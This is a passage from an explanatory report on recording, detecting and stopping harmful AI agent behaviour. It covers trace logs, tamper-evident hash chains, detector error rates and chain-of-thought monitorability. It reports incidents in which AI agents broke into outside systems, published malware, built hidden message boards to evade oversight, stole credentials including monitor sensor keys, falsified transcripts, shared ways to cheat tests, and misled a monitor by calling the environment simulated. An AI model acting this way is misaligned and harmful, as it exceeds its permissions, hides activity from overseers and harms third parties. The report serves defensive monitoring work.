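The record of a policy decision needs to include the version of the rule that was applied, because the rule may change later. Definitions of actions can change too. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, customers define their own actions, so the meaning of "pay invoice" can change. Each record points to the definition in force at the time, and nobody can edit old definitions. Otherwise an auditor might judge a past payment by the current definition.

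A trace can also be too short. In the earlier example of the confidential report, an agent could save a summary one day and email it the next. The two actions would then appear in separate traces, each of which would look harmless. Microsoft recommends an identifier that lasts as long as the agent's memory, so that investigators can find every conversation that might have influenced the email.

The harness also has to send the trace identifier with the request. If the payment service stores the identifier, investigators can find the payment at once. Otherwise, they have to match records by time and amount, which is unreliable when an agent makes dozens of similar payments.

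### A shared vocabulary

Agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents, often record the same step under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common way to send telemetry and a set of *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names for its fields. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that without these conventions, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway.

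The conventions cover the first four spans of the invoice trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for the start of the agent's work, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `chat` for a model call, `retrieval` for a search and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Only the type of operation and the provider are required for every model call. Most other fields are recommended, or required only when the information is available.

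Neither document has an operation for a policy decision or a business effect, so a company has to design those spans itself. The closest standard field is optional and records the result a tool returned. The fields for model calls and tool calls also don't identify the person who started the task, so the company has to add that information if it wants to know whose authority the agent used.

Further conventions apply to agents that reach their tools through MCP. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields for the method called, the protocol version and the resource's address. According to Wang, the conventions also define spans for both sides of an MCP connection and a way to pass the trace identifier across it.

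Very little of this vocabulary is stable. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. On 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Just before the move, the only stable fields in the document on model calls were the error type and the server's address and port, none of which is specific to AI. Greptime (2026), a database company, found no public date for when the conventions would become stable, but considered the core concepts settled enough to build on. The project's Python helper package for recording AI calls was still in beta on 23 October (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

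If a field name changes, a security team that searches for tool calls under the old name will find nothing and may conclude that the agent made none. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent sudden changes by asking existing software to keep its old names until the customer opts into the new ones. As a result, two applications in one company can use different names for the same thing. A company can protect itself by staying on one version and regularly checking that its searches still find a known test event.

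A framework doesn't record anything under the agreed names until someone adds code to do so. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find places in the framework to attach this code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain the code as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work. A program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry, and engineers review the plan and the code.

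### What each source can answer

OpenAI distinguishes three sources of telemetry: the access gateway, the endpoint (the laptop or server on which the agent runs) and the harness. The payment service is a fourth. If the invoice agent had renewed the document-signing subscription, each would hold a different part of the explanation:

| Source | What its records show | Evidence about the renewal | What they leave out |
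|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The attempted action and the authority behind it | A request to pay $1,200 on the clerk's behalf, and the decision | Steps inside the agent and requests that bypass the gateway |
| Endpoint | The state of the machine and the program | The expected program was running, with no sign of an intruder | The purpose of the payment |
| Harness | What the agent read and what it was trying to do | An expiry notice, followed by a plan to renew | Steps that nobody wrote code to record |
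| Payment service | What changed | A completed payment and its reference number | Why the agent asked for it |

Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a fix on its own initiative. Staff later read the model's written reasoning in its logs. According to Clinton, the agent had noted that its assigned work was done and then asked, "What if I fixed the problem?" The harness's records were valuable because the Slack messages alone would have shown the request but not how the agent arrived at it. How far such reasoning can be trusted is a question of monitorability.

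Harness records are also the easiest for a compromised agent to falsify, because the harness is part of the agent. If the harness and gateway records differ on what the agent requested, investigators should usually rely on the gateway's.

### Attempts and effects

A record of an attempt can be wrong about the outcome in either direction. If the payment service sends $1,840 but its reply gets lost, the harness records a timeout, the agent tries again, and the service pays a second time. The harness's log then shows one failed payment and one successful payment, while the bank statement shows two payments. The gateway might also permit a payment that the service declines because the account is short of money, so the gateway's log would contain a permitted payment that never happened.

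OpenAI recommends that responders see the agent's attempted action, the policy decision and the effect together. They can then tell whether a control blocked an unsafe attempt or an unauthorised effect occurred. After a suspected leak, this determines whether the company has to warn its customers or only repair the agent.

The best evidence of an action's effect comes from the system where the effect took place. The tool's result is weaker evidence because it reaches the trace through the harness, and because "success" may mean only that the service accepted the request. A payment service might accept a transfer and reject it an hour later. The trace would then need a later update, or a payment reference that investigators could look up.

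Some actions leave no change to record. If an agent reads a confidential file, for example, the only direct evidence may be an entry in the storage service's access log, such as an AWS CloudTrail data event.

### What customers receive

Anthropic's Claude Cowork can send a customer an OpenTelemetry stream with an entry for every tool call. According to Clinton, each entry records the tool's name, the MCP server, the parameters, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the user and the session. An administrator chooses the destination, which can be the company's SIEM, the central system where its security team collects and searches event records. The team can then compare the agent's actions with sign-ins and network traffic.

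Cowork's activity was missing from the formal audit logs and, in July 2026, also from Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for retrieving records. Clinton acknowledged that customers needed both. The stream contains much of the same information, but an administrator has to set it up. A customer that hadn't done so before an incident might have no record of the agent's tool calls, the same gap that CloudTrail once left.

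Microsoft offers tracing for agents built on its Foundry platform and a software kit that sends OpenTelemetry data to Agent 365, its management product. Both were in preview when Microsoft described them. Microsoft advises companies to make observability a condition of release, and says an agent may not be ready for production if its team can't reconstruct a run from the records.

AWS extended CloudTrail, a log its customers already had, to cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. AWS's *Document history* dates this support to 23 October 2023. AWS then added data events for Bedrock's guardrails in July 2024, models in September 2024, stored prompts in January 2025 and sessions in March 2025. CloudTrail records these events only if customers select them, as with reads of stored files.

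Each provider can record only what happens on its own platform. If an agent on Bedrock pays an invoice through an outside service, CloudTrail can show calls to Bedrock but not the payment. The customer has to assemble the full trace from several providers' records.

### How a log can reveal tampering

Even a complete trace has limited value in a dispute if the company could have edited it. A *hash-linked log* makes edits detectable. Each entry's hash, or fingerprint, covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

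*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry *i*, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the hash of the previous entry, and *H* is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, such as 0, in place of a previous hash.

A toy version of *H* shows how this works. Take seven times the amount paid, add three times the previous hash, and keep the last three digits. Someone later edits the second of three entries, changing $1,840 to $1,480:

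| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $310 | 170 | $310 | 170 |
| 2 | $1,840 | 390 | $1,480 | 870 |
| 3 | $95 | 835 | $95 | 275 |

If the editor changes only the amount, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 390. If the editor also replaces that hash with 870, entry 3 no longer matches its own hash of 835, which was calculated using 390. The editor would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

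The toy function makes it easy to hide an edit. For example, a change to $840 would go unnoticed because it also produces 390. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

An intruder who can edit the database can quickly recalculate the hashes, so Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry with a secret key. Each customer has its own key, which a key-management service uses but never releases. Without access to the signing service, the intruder can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries.

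Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service can still rewrite the log. The operator could change entry 2, recalculate the hashes and have the service sign them again, and the new log would pass every check. A customer who exported the log earlier could detect the change, because the last hash in their copy would be 835, while the new log would end in 275. Customers need to export the log regularly and keep the copies where the operator can't reach them. They can check the copies with a separate program, without relying on the vendor's systems.

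Hash-linking also doesn't prove that a log is complete. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still match. An export has to state what period it covers and whether it contains everything from that period. Oswal and Cadeddu once got this wrong, and now insist that the software report an export as incomplete whenever it can't tell whether anything is missing. No export can include a payment that bypassed the gateway, because the log never had an entry for it.

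### The verifier that checked nothing

A hash-linked log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Oswal and Cadeddu report that during development of their product, a verifier checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They found similar faults elsewhere, including a set of alerts that no program was evaluating.

These components reported a healthy status whenever they found no errors, so a verifier that had checked no entries would give the same report as one that had checked a million and found nothing wrong. A safer status would include the number of entries checked and the time of the last check, so that a count of zero would stand out. A company could also test the verifier by giving it a deliberately damaged log and confirming that it raises an alarm.

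The same weakness can affect any security record. If a dashboard shows no suspicious tool calls, the agents may have behaved well, but the data stream may also have stopped, or someone may have renamed a field that the dashboard reads.

### Full records and privacy

A full record of the invoice agent's work would include suppliers' bank details, employees' messages and anything else in the mailbox. It would also copy that information from systems with strict access rules into one that engineers routinely search, so the log could become the source of a serious leak.

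Microsoft argues for recording prompts and answers because they are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack. They can also show when an agent stopped following its user and began following planted text. Microsoft accepts that companies must balance recording against privacy and limits on how long they keep data. OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out prompts and answers unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's Cowork includes prompts in its stream by default, while Anthropic's Claude Code includes them only on request. Clinton advises customers to settle privacy questions before they turn on Cowork's stream.

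OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. A company can also put content directly in the spans, which suits testing with data that isn't sensitive. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers could then see that a model call took eight seconds without being able to read the invoice, while a few investigators could see both the span and the invoice.

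Storing content outside the log also eases a conflict between privacy and tamper-evidence. Deleting personal data from a hash-linked log breaks the chain, but if the log holds only a hash of the content, the company can delete the original without breaking the chain. Naik and colleagues put SHA-256 hashes of content in the ledger of their own governance product. A hash alone doesn't protect short, predictable content such as an invoice amount, because someone could hash every possible amount until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing prevents this.

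Companies can also remove data before they store it. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes coding agents' telemetry as expensive to store and hard to interpret, and proposes filtering it first. TrueFoundry's gateway can strip requests and answers from the data it exports while keeping token counts, timings and model names. Wang warns that customers must still check any other fields they add, since a developer may have copied a bank account number into one.

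An auditor may not need to read prompts. Bandara and colleagues propose short-lived, read-only programs that inspect settings instead. Such a program could confirm that an application is set to remove personal data from its logs, but not that the removal works, which someone would have to test with sample data.

*Sampling*, or keeping only some traces, reduces cost and exposure but is risky for security. Software often decides whether to keep a span when the step it records begins, before anyone knows how that step will end. For a tool call, the only field that software is expected to supply at that point under OpenTelemetry is the type of operation. A sampling rule could use that field to keep every tool call, but not to pick out the payments that later go wrong.

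All these methods make an investigation harder. If the invoice agent followed a planted instruction, a record without content might show which email the agent read but not the instruction's wording. If the attacker or an automatic clean-up had since deleted the email, nobody could recover that wording. A reasonable compromise is to keep the content for a few weeks with tightly restricted access, and to keep the record of actions, decisions and effects for much longer. The Capital One theft went unnoticed for 117 days, so a few weeks will sometimes be too short.

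### How agent records compare with CloudTrail

| Test | CloudTrail | Records of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through it | Yes for management events, but not for data events | Only for steps that developers have instrumented or that cross a gateway |
| It operates outside the thing it governs | Yes | Yes for gateways and payment services, but not for harnesses |
| It gives the same decision for the same input | Yes, for the same type of event and settings | Not if sampling is random |
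| It is on by default | Yes for management events, but not for data events | Usually not, since someone has to add code or choose a destination |
| The customer can check its record | Yes | Yes if the customer holds its own copy, though omissions are hard to find |

CloudTrail's main advantage is that AWS receives every request to its own services, while no company sees everything an agent does. The closest equivalent is the payment service, which can record every payment it makes, regardless of which agent requested it or whether that agent's developers added telemetry.

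Engineers can also learn more from CloudTrail's entries about ordinary programs than they could from similar entries about agents. If a backup job deletes a server, an engineer can read the job's code to find out why. The invoice agent's code would not explain a renewal, because the model chose to renew after reading a particular set of documents and might choose differently if the task ran again. Explaining the renewal depends on records of what the model read, which companies have the strongest privacy reasons not to keep.

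## Detecting harmful behaviour and responding to it

A company that discovers an unwanted renewal in next month's accounts can use its records to explain the payment, but it is too late to prevent it. To act in time, the company needs a detector, which is software that examines an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alert. It also needs a way to stop the agent after an alert.

### Four kinds of detector

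Companies use four main kinds of detector and often combine them. The speeds and costs in this table are rough.

| Detector | What it examines | What it produces | Speed and cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Particular fields, such as a recipient or a web address | A match or no match | Well under a millisecond; almost free | Misses any harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
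| Comparison with normal behaviour | Patterns of activity over time | A score for how unusual the activity is | Seconds to minutes; cheap | Flags harmless changes and misses harm that resembles routine work |
| Trained classifier | The text of requests, replies and actions | A probability of harm | A fraction of a second; moderate | Flags legitimate work that resembles harmful work |
| Model acting as judge | The task, the proposed action and often the earlier steps | A verdict, usually with reasons | Often seconds; expensive | Gives inconsistent verdicts, and the text under review can mislead it |

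Fixed rules work for harm that somebody can describe in advance, such as a payment to an account that isn't on file. They also take little computation, so they can run over enormous collections of records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the stored records of its models' work, for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan looked for simple signs, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Anthropic's model Claude for a slower review. A scan that flags so many transcripts would be useless as an alarm, but this one reduced the number Claude had to review by 98%.

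A detector can also learn what a program normally does and flag departures from it. At Capital One, the firewall's role did not normally list storage buckets, so this method might have exposed the theft in March instead of July. The method suits agents less well, because an agent that exists for one task has no history and a new model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's incident-response agent first asked another agent to write a fix just after its model changed, and this method would probably have flagged that harmless request. The detector can also miss misbehaviour that was present from the start, because it treats that behaviour as normal.

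Developers train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the text going into and out of its public models and block work such as writing malware. A single flagged turn can end a session. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during its own security tests because they would flag too much of the activity.

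A model acting as judge can consider more context. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a setting called auto mode has a judge check each proposed action unless an explicit rule already allows it. If the judge denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting that reviews actions needing extra permissions.

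Judging long tasks this way can be expensive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts from an incident at OpenAI. They spent roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers their experiments. They say the agents were often unreliable.

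Any of these detectors can run before an action takes effect or afterwards. A live detector can block the action, but it also delays every harmless action it checks. An offline detector causes no delay and can examine the whole task, but by then the harm may have happened.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents while taking security tests. Each test asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

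In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

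Anthropic had recorded the models' actions and written reasoning, but its staff had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff began searching 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By the next day they had found three of the four incidents, the earliest of those three dating from April. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, but PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package at the time.

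Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. A live monitor could also have limited them, since each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic later ran several monitors on transcripts from the first three incidents. The table shows how much of each model's activity they flagged.

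| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, judging actions only | More than 40% of turns | More than 40% of turns | More than 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | 55% of actions | 66% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | About 50% of actions during the attack | About 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

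The classifiers did well partly because they block offensive security work in general. With the instructions included, they would have stopped each test near the start, before the model reached a real target. Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the judge was instructed not to block. The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

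Auto mode alerts the user only after three denials in a row, so its low denial rate on the internal model also makes alerts less likely. If denials occurred at random, any three consecutive actions would have had a 29% chance of triggering an alert for Mythos 5, and about a one in 2,900 chance for the internal model. In Anthropic's limited experiments, the internal model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, but the first denial could have come too late to prevent harm.

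Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Because it was built in response to them, this is weaker evidence than a test on new attacks would be. Detection rates alone also don't show whether a monitor is usable, because a monitor that flagged every action would catch every attack.

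### Ten harmful calls in a million

Suppose that a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and that 10 of the calls are harmful. The company's detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would raise nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alert in 112 would be real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, which is a day's work for ten or eleven people.

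This is the base-rate problem: when harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless activity produces far more false alerts than real ones. If *N* calls include *h* harmful ones, and the detector catches a share *d* of the harmful calls and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

share of alerts that are real = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*))

Half the alerts would be real if the detector raised only nine false alerts a day. That would require a false-alarm rate of 9 ÷ 999,990, or about 0.0009%, which is 111 times lower than 0.1%.

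| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1.5 hours |

A detector that caught all 10 harmful calls would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%, and would hardly change the workload.

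A company can make better use of an imperfect detector if it ranks alerts by how much harm the flagged call could do. Suppose that 2% of calls, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, could do serious harm, and that they include 8 of the 10 harmful calls. The detector would raise about 27 alerts on these calls, 7 of them real. Reviewers could check all 27 in a little over two hours and leave the other alerts for later. This works only if the company knows which actions are dangerous, and Anthropic's experience with permission to post on Slack shows how easily a company can misjudge one.

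A second detector can also check the alerts from the first. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real. The benefit would be much smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes, for instance by misclassifying the same misleading text.

Random sampling is less useful for catching rare harm. Reviewing 10% of the 1,009 alerts would take about eight hours and find, on average, one of the nine real ones. Sampling works well for estimating how often a detector is wrong. It can also expose an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, if the company samples actions from every task. The four Claude incidents involved seven test runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of complete runs, it would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven. If it had instead reviewed 10% of the actions in every run, it would almost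 certainly have seen part of an attack that lasted a hundred actions.

False alerts also affect how people treat real ones. Reviewers who find one real alert in 112 have good reason to expect the next one to be false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false positives. Those warnings were about faulty training tasks, not attacks, but a security team with the same habit could miss a real attack.

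### OpenAI's message board

At OpenAI, a detector raised a correct alert two weeks before agents broke into another company, and staff let the agents continue. The agents were working on training tasks and security tests in environments that were supposed to be isolated. They could get software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally, and they discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI published a detailed timeline in its technical report:

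| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | – |
| Late May | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
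| 4–5 July | Heavy use took Artifactory offline | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They revoked credentials and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again and created a new message board | Security tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | – |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert about unusual identity-related calls led responders to stop the tests and connect them with the Hugging Face break-in |

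Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI therefore had a great deal of evidence, including the agents' written reasoning. However, the collected data omitted a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

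On 27 June, the responders had the right facts but no rule that required them to stop the test, so a more sensitive detector would not have corrected the decision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume.

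OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is practical only if the detector rarely marks harmless activity as severe, because applying it to 1,000 false alerts a day would constantly interrupt useful work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

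OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The alert on 27 June arrived even earlier than this hypothetical one would have.

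A monitor needs to check for unauthorised communication in general, as well as on specific services. A rule that blocks message boards on Artifactory will miss the same behaviour on another service. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also took over a public wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on their tests.

### Stopping an agent

Once responders decide to act, they have to stop the agent's work and revoke its authority. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because neither accomplishes the other. Suppose an administrator shuts down an invoice agent that has already passed a payment token to another agent. The second agent may be able to use the token until it expires. If the administrator instead revokes the token but leaves the invoice agent running, a payment it has already submitted may still go through, and it can keep using any other access it has.

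The OpenAI incident shows that the access agents obtain can remain usable after those agents have stopped. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate test, using a different model, found the stolen key and used it to create a new administrator token. Replacing the key would have made the stolen copy useless, but ending the earlier agents' tasks could not have prevented the later agents from using it.

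A *kill switch* is a control that stops an agent or removes its access at once. It works only if a gateway or other software outside the agent checks it before every action, as Oswal and Cadeddu's gateway does. If a gateway checks the switch only every five minutes, an agent that makes 200 calls a minute could complete 1,000 more calls after an administrator activates it.

Administrators of Anthropic's Cowork can disable connectors for every user with one switch, which also affects sessions already under way. Clinton also recommends planning smaller steps, such as removing access from one group or disabling only the actions that change data in one outside service. These steps let a company contain one faulty agent without stopping everyone else's work.

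Companies also need to test the command that lets a model abandon a task. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the test, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other targets and broke into an outside organisation's systems. Testing the command beforehand with an impossible task might have exposed the fault.

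OpenAI recommends that companies automate only limited responses they have approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear cases to people. Pausing one invoice agent is easy to reverse if the alert proves false, but revoking every credential in the finance department could do more damage than the agent. Severe cases may still require broad action, so a company should know beforehand who can order it and what conditions must be met before work resumes.

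Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. PyPI could remove the malicious package, but 15 systems had already run it. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not be sure that all the agents' copies of its private code were deleted. After an irreversible action, responders can only limit further harm, warn the people affected and repair what they can.

### Days and minutes

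Clinton compares a misaligned agent with an employee who misuses their access, because both act through permissions the company gave them. Clinton cites the Ponemon Institute's 2026 finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that companies need to respond to agents in minutes.

The incidents at the AI companies support that argument, although the intervals are not strictly comparable:

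| Incident | Interval | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | From the attack in January to discovery in August | Seven months |
| OpenAI message board | From the first note to the start of containment | 69 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | From the first access to its production systems to the start of containment at OpenAI | 9 days |
| Malicious PyPI package | From publication to automatic removal | 1 hour |

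Even an hour was too long to prevent harm from the package. Containment can also take much longer than the first response suggests. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It reported that it had shut down the affected family of research models by 23 July, but then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

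OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and responders to a severe alert then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass, although the most severe alerts should reach staff sooner. In an hour, an agent making 200 calls a minute could make 12,000 calls. These limits are a large improvement on 67 days, but only an automatic block can reliably stop a fast agent before its next action.

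### The Binance theft

Outside attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after spending months infiltrating its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their route included a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

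Binance published this account on 3 November, five days after the theft, so it must have had records good enough to reconstruct much of the route. But despite these records, it had not removed the intruders during the months before the theft. Capital One was in a similar position before an outsider warned it.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers after the theft. Withdrawing those credentials when the engineers' computers were first compromised could have mattered more than any later control. Narrow permissions for the AI tool could also have limited what the attackers gained by hijacking it, though how much depends on which systems they could already reach without it.

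In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber security expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, which exposed risks from fake interviews and poor security around AI at work. Ordinary security measures against the fake interview or the tampered developer tool might have stopped the attack before it reached the AI tool. Misuse of the AI tool would have been harder to detect, because requests from a genuine internal tool can look legitimate. Comparing the tool's requests with its normal activity would have been more likely to reveal the misuse than checking only its credentials.

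The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reports that Binance is investing more in AI-enabled detection. Better detection may help, but someone would still have to act on an alert and quickly cut off the compromised engineers and the tool.

### How threat detection in the cloud compares

Cloud companies already sell services that look for attacks in customers' accounts. Amazon's GuardDuty analyses activity logs and network records, and can raise an alert when someone makes a call from the Tor network, as the intruder did at Capital One. These services have the same base-rate problem, but their task is easier in one respect, because a call that deletes a server means much the same thing in every account, while judging an agent's payment may require knowing what its user asked for and what it had read.

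Either kind of detector may be off when a company needs it. Customers have to turn on GuardDuty, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

A cloud detection service also runs outside the customer's programs, so an intruder in one of those programs can't easily tamper with it. Agent monitors need the same separation. On 19 July, the agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised that day's alert.

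## Monitorability, or how far a model's behaviour can be monitored

A company can keep a complete log, protect its monitor from tampering, and still not know why an agent acted. Suppose the log shows that the invoice agent read an expiry notice, an old purchase order and an email containing hidden text, then paid $1,200 to renew the document-signing subscription. The agent may have renewed deliberately, because it inferred that the subscription would help with its task. It may have mistaken the notice for an approved invoice, or it may have obeyed the hidden text. All three explanations fit the log, but the first calls for narrower authority, the second for a better check on invoices, and the third for a search for an attacker.

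The model's chain of thought can help decide between them. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish *auditability* (whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions) from *legibility* (whether anyone can understand them). They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

### The model and the monitor

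Monitorability depends on the model and on what its provider lets others see, so it is separate from the quality of any one monitor. A monitor may miss a bad payment because it is a poor monitor, or because nothing it could see showed that the payment was bad.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways in which a model's reasoning can cause even a good monitor to fail. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information (a failure of faithfulness) or include it in a form the monitor can't interpret (a failure of legibility). OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness because complete faithfulness is hard to measure and unnecessary. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

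Every measurement of monitorability uses a monitor, so the score depends on both the monitor and the model. Researchers therefore use the same monitor when they compare models.

### How researchers measure it

In production, nobody has a complete list of a model's harmful actions to check a monitor against. Researchers therefore build tasks in which they know whether a given behaviour occurred. In an *intervention* task, they change one thing in the prompt and test whether the monitor detects that the change influenced the answer. Other tasks require a particular reasoning step, or have an outcome that software can verify, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

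A monitor can read a model's actions, its reasoning or both. Comparing the results shows how much the reasoning adds, which can be a great deal. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, monitorability was much lower for every model when the monitor saw only the reply to the user.

OpenAI's December 2025 study of chain-of-thought monitorability introduced a score called g-mean², which combines detection with false alarms. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the formula for intervention tasks:

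g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR<sub>0</sub> × TNR<sub>1</sub>)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags. TNR<sub>0</sub> is the share of runs without the intervention that the monitor correctly does not flag. TNR<sub>1</sub> is the same share for runs that had the intervention but did not show the behaviour.

Suppose an agent chooses between suppliers A and B 100 times. It then faces the same choice another 100 times, with an added remark that the finance director's brother owns B. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and flags any run in which the remark seems to have influenced the choice.

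| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses B | 20 runs, 2 flagged | 60 runs, 30 flagged |
| Agent chooses A | 80 runs, none flagged | 40 runs, 4 flagged |

1. The remark raised the number of choices of B from 20 to 60. At least 40 of the 60 are therefore due to the remark, or two-thirds, though nobody can tell which 40.
2. The monitor flagged half of the 60. Dividing a half by two-thirds gives a TPR of 0.75. The formula caps this figure at 1.
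3. Without the remark, the monitor left 98 of 100 runs alone, so TNR<sub>0</sub> is 0.98. With the remark, it left alone 36 of the 40 runs that ended in A, so TNR<sub>1</sub> is 0.90.
4. The score is 0.75 × √(0.98 × 0.90), or about 0.70.

A monitor that flagged every run, or none, would score 0. But a crude monitor that flagged every choice of B would still score 0.89, even though it would wrongly flag 20 of the 100 runs without the remark. A company should therefore look at the false-alarm rate as well as the score. Even the 2% rate in the example would overwhelm reviewers where harmful actions are rare.

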